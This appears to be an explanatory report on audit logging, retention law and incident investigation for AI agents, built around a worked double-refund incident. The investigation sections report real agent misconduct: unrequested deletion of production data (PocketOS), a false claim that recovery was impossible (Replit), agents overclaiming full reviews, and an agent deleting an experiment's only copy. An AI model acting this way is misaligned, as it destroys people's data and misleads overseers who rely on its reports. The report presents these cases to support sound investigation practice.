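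Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American stockbrokers to keep a memorandum of every customer's order to buy or sell securities, "whether executed or unexecuted". Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep it for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. If a broker's AI agent receives an order and the policy gate refuses it, the broker probably still needs the memorandum, so a log of only successful tool calls would be incomplete. Brokers can keep electronic records either in write-once storage or in a system with a "complete time-stamped audit trail" of changes and deletions.

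The retailer isn't a broker, but tax and accounting laws generally require it to keep records of sales and refunds for several years.

The main rule for card payments is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card networks impose through contracts. It requires companies to keep audit logs for "at least 12 months", with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. The logs must identify the user, type of event, time, result and affected data. The refund agent sends Stripe a payment identifier, `pi_7Kx`, and never handles the card number, so most of this duty falls on Stripe.

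That changes if Dana types her card number and security code into the chat, because both then enter the model's context, the transcript and perhaps the trace. PCI DSS forbids companies that accept cards from keeping the security code once the bank has authorised the payment, even if it is encrypted. A log that included the code would break this rule, so the retailer has to remove such codes before it stores anything.

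The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires American hospitals and health insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. Activity includes reading, so a log of changed rows would miss part of it, such as a clinic's agent opening the wrong patient's file while moving an appointment. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, which clerks and agents would defeat by sharing a password. It sets no retention period for activity logs. Organizations must keep the policies and other documentation it requires for six years, and a cautious clinic would keep its logs for as long.

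None of these rules requires a record of the model's input, so a company could comply with all of them and still be unable to explain why its agent acted.

### The conflict with data protection

The text that explains an agent's action often contains a lot of personal data. Suppose Dana writes that the espresso machine burned her hand and that she needs the money for rent. Her message contains health and financial information, and the same context may include her address and earlier orders. An investigator would want all of it, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies if the retailer sells to people in the EU, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The retailer may keep it only as long as that purpose requires, and customers can ask for its erasure.

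The AI Act does not settle this conflict in favour of logging. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 regulation confirms that the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from two exceptions. Article 12 requires relevant events to be recorded, so a company can't cite it as a reason to keep every prompt in full.

The right to erasure also has exceptions for data that a company must keep under EU or national law or needs for legal claims. The provider of a hiring agent can probably rely on the six-month rule once that rule applies. The retailer can't, because its refund agent isn't high-risk, but it can rely on national accounting law to keep the amount and date of a refund. Accounting law is a weak reason to keep Dana's remark about her rent. An American rule such as the SEC's doesn't count as a legal obligation under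 this exception, so a company active in both the EU and the US may face conflicting duties.

The most workable compromise is to give different parts of the record different lifetimes:

| Part of the record | Possible period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, order number, approval, old and new status | As long as accounting law requires | These fields document the payment |
| Returns policy, instructions to the model, tool descriptions | Indefinitely | They normally contain no personal data |
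| Customer's messages, tool results, reasoning text | Six months | Most complaints arrive within that time |
| Passwords and card security codes | Never stored | They explain nothing about the refund |

The GDPR lets the company choose the retention period but expects it to justify the choice, so six months is only a suggestion for the refund agent. If a run is disputed, the retailer should suspend deletion for that run only. It also needs to be able to suspend deletion if an authority intervenes. For example, the EU's AI Office can order the operators it supervises to keep all the data it considers necessary for checking compliance.

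Under this compromise, an accountant who discovers in month eight that the agent misread the returns policy can still find out which refunds it made and which version of the policy it used, but she can't read what the customers wrote. Suspending deletion doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Masking and encryption reduce the risk but don't remove the duty. A customer number that replaces Dana's name is still personal data as long as the retailer can look up whose it is. Destroying an encryption key erases a text only if no readable copy survives elsewhere, for example in a developer's trace or with the company that runs the model. The retailer therefore needs a list of every place where its software stores the agent's context before it can honestly confirm an erasure.

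### What governments advise about agents

Official guidance on agents asks for far more logging than the AI Act, but little of it is binding.

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its internal reasoning and memory use. They want companies to log changes in identity and privilege, store tool results in human-readable form, and keep one unified log of all exchanges between agents. If one agent delegates work to another, the record should show the chain of permissions and when each expires. The agencies also recommend software that flags any difference between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, much like comparing intent records with database changes.

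The guidance is voluntary and sets no retention period. It gives little help with the privacy problem that such extensive monitoring creates. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets an agent pay out money is arguably not following that advice, however good its logs are.

The Australian Government's addendum on AI agents, part of the AI technical standard for its own agencies, sets requirements that agencies "must" meet, including an accountable person, human oversight and an explanation of how the system decides. It suggests reviewable records that trace decisions back to agents' actions as one way to meet these requirements. It also says agencies "should" capture the prompts that agents create and all inputs and outputs needed for record-keeping. The same criterion asks agencies to limit what agents' memory retains and to dispose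 of it, but leaves each agency to resolve the conflict between record-keeping and data protection.

The addendum also suggests recording a model's chain of thought to document its reasoning, or a separate explanation of the decision if the reasoning might reveal personal data. Such text often omits what influenced the model, so an agency should not rely on it alone. The Australian Government describes the addendum as best-practice guidance, and the addendum places no duty on private companies.

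Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before release, to give agents identities that make their actions traceable, and to require a person's approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. The framework focuses more on restricting agents beforehand than the AI Act's logging articles do, so it is more useful for preventing bad payments than for deciding how long to keep payment records.

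In the United States, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. In a concept paper, one of its centres asks how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and record their actions verifiably. Neither has created any duties so far. However, federal agencies must apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls to their information systems, including any agents that run on them. The catalogue requires audit records to include the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identity of anyone or anything involved. These details cover most of what a payment record needs, but not the authority for the action or the information the model was given.

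| Actor | Duty | Record | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Events relevant to risk, changes and operation | 6 months | EU law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Keep the logs it controls | The system's automatic logs | 6 months | EU law, from the same dates |
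| American stockbroker | Document every customer order | Memorandum, including unexecuted orders | 3 years | Binding law |
| Company that handles card data | Log activity and review the logs | User, event, time, result, affected data | 12 months | Binding by contract |
| American hospital or health insurer | Record and examine activity | Use of systems with patient data | None stated for logs | Binding law |
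| Company with data on people in the EU | Minimise personal data and erase it when due | Any log that contains such data | None; the purpose sets a maximum | Binding law |
| Australian government agency | Make a person accountable and explain decisions | Reviewable records of agents' actions | None stated | "Must" within government guidance |
| American federal agency | Apply NIST's audit controls | Event, time, place, source, outcome, identity | Set by the agency | Binding on agencies |
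| Organisation following the Five Eyes guidance | Monitor and log all agent operations | Tool use, reasoning, privileges, delegation | None stated | Voluntary |
| Company following Singapore's framework | Limit agents and keep their actions traceable | Actions linked to an agent's identity | None stated | Voluntary |

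## Investigating an incident and rehearsing for one

At 14:50, a customer writes to the retailer that she has received a $40 refund twice. A batch of espresso machines had shipped without milk jugs, and the refund agent was refunding $40 to every buyer who complained. Stripe lists two refunds for each of 37 orders, all made between 14:00 and 14:20. Stripe would have blocked refunds totaling more than the price of a machine, but $80 is far below that. The refunds also stayed under the policy gate's limits of $200 per refund and $8,000 per hour.

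### The order of work

The fault could lie with the model, the retailer's own software, a clerk or a thief, so the first steps have to suit all four.

1. Stop the agent's credentials. An administrator disables the agent's Stripe key, database account and mail access, and pauses the relay, which may have more refunds waiting in the outbox. The duplicates ended at 14:20, but nobody knows why, so they could start again. Clerks can keep working because they have their own key.
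2. Preserve the logs. The administrator suspends deletion for the affected runs and copies the records that expire soonest, such as the database's change log and the developer's trace. This has to happen before anyone restarts the agent or installs an older version. Sending the log's latest hash to the auditor protects the investigators if someone later suspects them of editing it.
3. Establish what changed, using Stripe's list and the database instead of the agent's records.
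4. Join each change to its intent record by run identifier and action identifier.
5. Trace the authority for each action and the text that the model had received.
6. Choose the repairs, and record each one as a new action with its own approval.

Steps 3 to 5 come down to seven queries:

| Query | Answer | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Which payments have had more than one refund since yesterday? | 37, all between 14:00 and 14:20 | A fault that began earlier or is still producing duplicates |
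| Which of these 74 refunds are in the retailer's own refunds table? | 37, the second of each pair | Relying on that table, in which nothing looks wrong |
| Which have an intent record? | All 74, from the support agent | A clerk, the website or a thief using the key directly |
| Do any two share an action identifier or idempotency key? | No | One request that Stripe carried out twice |
| How many runs handled each order? | One | A complaint that started the agent twice |
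| What permitted the second refund? | The gate, under an unchanged rule | A new rule or a mistaken approval |
| What had the model received just before it asked again? | A tool result, "refund failed" | A customer who asked for a second payment |

The last answer points to the retailer's own software. The execution records show that Stripe had not replied to the first request within two seconds, but the effect records show that it had paid the refund anyway. At 13:55 the retailer had installed version 3.8.2 of its agent software, which shortened the wait for a reply to two seconds and reported a timeout as a failure. The executor normally refuses a second refund while the first is unresolved, but it counted a failed refund as resolved. The model requested the refund again, and the new request got its own key.

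The refunds that were not duplicated support this explanation. The new version handled another 21 refunds in the same 20 minutes, but Stripe answered those within two seconds and none had a duplicate. Timeouts occasionally occurred under the old version too, but they produced the message "outcome unknown" and no second payment. Stripe's replies became faster at 14:20, so the duplicates stopped even though the fault remained.

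Each system needs a different repair. An employee adds the 37 missing rows to the refunds table, in a transaction that rolls back unless it adds exactly 37. Without those rows, the gate would keep undercounting what these customers have received. The retailer can either ask the customers to return the money or write off 37 × $40 = $1,480. The retailer also searches the agent's memory for notes that the first refund failed. The agent gets its credentials back only after a corrected version passes a test that reproduces the late reply.

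### The agent's explanation is a claim to check

Someone will probably ask the agent why it paid twice. It might reply that it was careless and should have checked for an earlier refund. That plausible answer would mislead the investigation, because the model had received a false result. A model asked about an earlier action generates its answer from the text in its context and has no separate record of what produced the action. Asking a question that presumes a mistake also makes an apology more likely.

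Two well-known statements by agents can be compared with what people later found. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder asked the agent for its reasons. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reproduces the reply and presents it as a written confession. After the Replit deletion, the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that his data could not be recovered.

| The agent's statement | What a check shows |
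|---|---|
| PocketOS: nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane confirms it |
| PocketOS: it had not read Railway's documentation | A log of its tool calls could settle this |
| PocketOS: it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | No log can confirm what led the model to act |
| PocketOS: it had violated every principle it was given | One rule it quotes concerns git commands, and this was a request to a cloud provider |
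| Replit: a rollback was impossible and all database versions were gone | Lemkin ran the rollback and recovered the data |

The PocketOS confession is partly right, but the passage Crane quotes omits the causes that were easiest to remove: the token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's API deleted volumes without delay. A company that accepted the confession as the finding of its investigation might write stricter instructions for the agent and leave the token where it was.

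Replit's agent made a testable claim about the state of a system. LatestLY quotes Lemkin's account of the claim and of the successful rollback. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The difference hardly matters to an investigator, because the remedy in both cases is to look up the options and try one on a copy.

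Ordinary reports by agents are also unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention that it had skipped files. The tasks were feasible, and nothing in the prompts encouraged the agents to lie.

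An agent's report can be honest and still leave out most of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real programming sessions and found that the final message referred to about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more closely. An investigator who starts from such a report may therefore reconstruct what the agent intended to do rather than what it did.

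Fluent self-criticism doesn't indicate insight either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which texts a teenager had written, then revealed the answers and asked for explanations. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model. In separate tests it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence.

The explanations still have some use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers to related questions. Once the agent's credentials are disabled, the retailer can therefore ask it for its account and use that as a list of things to check. If the agent mentions a failed refund, the investigator looks for that refund in Stripe.

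### What replay can do

The stored model outputs and tool results are enough to reconstruct a run step by step without calling the model. Investigators can also rerun parts of the software. *NovaFabric* offers a mode that runs the original command but gives it the recorded model outputs and tool results. An experimental mode lets the investigator change a recorded model output before rerunning the command. If the investigator changes a tool result instead, only the saved record changes.

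*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recordings to test new code. For the double refunds, the test would replay the model's two recorded tool calls and Stripe's late reply while running the executor live against a simulated Stripe. Version 3.8.2 would fail because it sends the second refund, while a corrected version that refuses to send it would pass. The retailer can repeat this test before every release.

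Chawla and Koul tried the method on six recorded failures with simulated models. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. The researchers then damaged the safeguards in the tools. Their tests caught every version that let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that replaced all the tools with recordings caught none, because the damaged code never ran.

To find out what the model would have done after a different message, investigators have to run it again, because the recording only shows what it did the first time. The new run may take a different course. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because rounding depends on how many requests the server processes together. Providers also change their models, so someone who runs the same prompt next month may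 be testing a different model. If the agent makes a tool call that it didn't make in the original run, the recording has no result for it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires a rule for handling such calls to be set before the replay starts.

This uncertainty is a reason to repeat the experiment, not to avoid it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Their alternative is to restore the state at one step, change only the part of the history under suspicion, and let the agent continue. The retailer could restore a run to the moment before the second tool call and continue it 20 times with each message:

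```text
"refund failed"       second refund requested in 18 of 20 runs
"outcome unknown"     second refund requested in  1 of 20 runs
```

Results like these invented ones would point to the false message as the probable cause. But the restored state has to match the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that comparing restored copies with one another can miss a mismatch. They restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original. An investigator should therefore first replay the unaltered history and compare it with the original run.

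### Finding the responsible step automatically

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have models do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. To create the Who&When benchmark, three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling this error in 184 failed runs.

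Later studies vary the records, runs, models and methods. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses long runs from programming and computer use. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the error back through that map.

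| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026, best general model | Not measured | 26.8% in programming, 32.3% in computer use |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026, short runs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| The same models, long runs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
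| Deng and colleagues, October 2026, Who&When | Up to 72.3% | Up to 52.7% |
| The same method, errors that researchers had injected | Up to 85.4% | Up to 80.3% |

The tests use different runs, so the rows don't form a single trend. On Who&When, the best accuracy at identifying the exact step has risen a great deal since 2025, but it is still only about half, and accuracy is lower on the long runs where people most need help. Training models specifically for this task may improve accuracy, since a small model that Rahman's team trained for it did better than all six of the larger general models they tested.

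Better records matter at least as much as better models. When Chen's team removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. Rerunning the suspected steps raised it to 33%. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, which favoured their own design, ordinary traces were enough to locate the exact step for only 10.8% of the planted faults, while their records of state transfers were enough for nearly all.

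The double refunds show why. A model that reads only the agent's log would probably blame the second call to `create_refund`, because nothing in that log shows that "refund failed" was false. It would need Stripe's record to find the earlier error. The answer also depends on which definition is used. Under Zhang's definition, the decisive error is the executor's false message. Under the one from Chen's team, a later checker is responsible if its job was to catch the error, and that checker might be the gate. The retailer can use these methods to decide where to look first, but they don't settle who pays.

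They also start from a run known to have failed, but Rahman's team found runs that passed their tests after causing serious damage. In one, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment and then completed its task. The retailer should therefore also examine a sample of its successful runs.

### Four rehearsals

The procedure depends on credentials, copies and programs that may not work when someone needs them. The retailer can find out beforehand with four exercises. The times are suggestions for a company of its size:

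| Rehearsal | Pass mark | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a harmless unrecorded change | It is on the next morning's list, and staff identify the account and route within a day | Nobody asks about it, or someone attributes it to a trigger without looking |
| Cut off the log store | An alarm within a minute and no side effects until the log is back | A refund at Stripe without an intent record |
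| Repeat a payment request | One refund at Stripe, and its result in the log | A second refund, or an outcome still unknown after an hour |
| Restore a backup | A separate copy, correct to the chosen minute, within two hours | Missing rows, or a password that only one absent colleague knows |

In the first exercise, an administrator uses the agent's database account to change a test order without going through the executor, and only one other person knows. In the second, the administrator uses a developer's account, because the nightly comparison may treat accounts differently.

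The second should be run in a test environment before anyone tries it on the live system during a quiet hour. The agent's messages need checking too. If the agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way while the executor is refusing refunds, the reduced mode has failed even though no money moved.

The payment exercise needs three variants, all using Stripe's test key. In the first, the executor sends the same request twice with the same idempotency key. In the second, it crashes just after the payment. Version 3.8.2 could have passed both. The third delays Stripe's reply past the executor's timeout and lets the agent react, which would have exposed the fault before any customer received $80.

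Instructions for restoring a backup can include risks that are easy to miss. Railway warns that restoring one of its backups removes any newer ones, so a team that picks the wrong date may lose the right copy. Replit's *Data recovery* describes different methods for development and live databases, so a rehearsal on the development database would prove little about restoring the live one. It lists seven days of history on one of Replit's plans.

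PocketOS's recovery also does not guarantee that other customers will get their data back. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS case when asking for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, and was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

### Four measures that can mislead

The first measure is coverage, the share of real side effects with a matching record. Coverage could have been 100% on the afternoon of the incident, because all 74 refunds had intent records, so the retailer also needs to count payments with more than one intent. It should look at unmatched changes by value as well as by number.

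The time to attribute a change runs from its discovery until someone has established which software made it, under what authority, and why. An average over solved cases looks better when the hardest cases stay unsolved, or when someone writes "agent error" and closes a case without establishing the cause. The retailer should therefore publish the number and age of open cases alongside the average, and have a second person check a few closed ones.

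The share of actions that can be undone depends heavily on what counts as an action. A refund normally has three side effects: a status the retailer can restore, a payment it can recover only with the customer's consent, and an email it can't recall. If the agent also starts adding a harmless label to each order, the reversible share rises from one in three to two in four, but customers are no safer. It is better to calculate the share separately for each tool, and to count an action as reversible only if the same kind of action was reversed in a recent rehearsal.

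Restore time is the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest to misread, because it is often counted from the start of the restore rather than from the loss of the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of contact between Railway's chief executive and Crane. By then, PocketOS had been without its data for more than 30 hours, and Crane had loaded a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.
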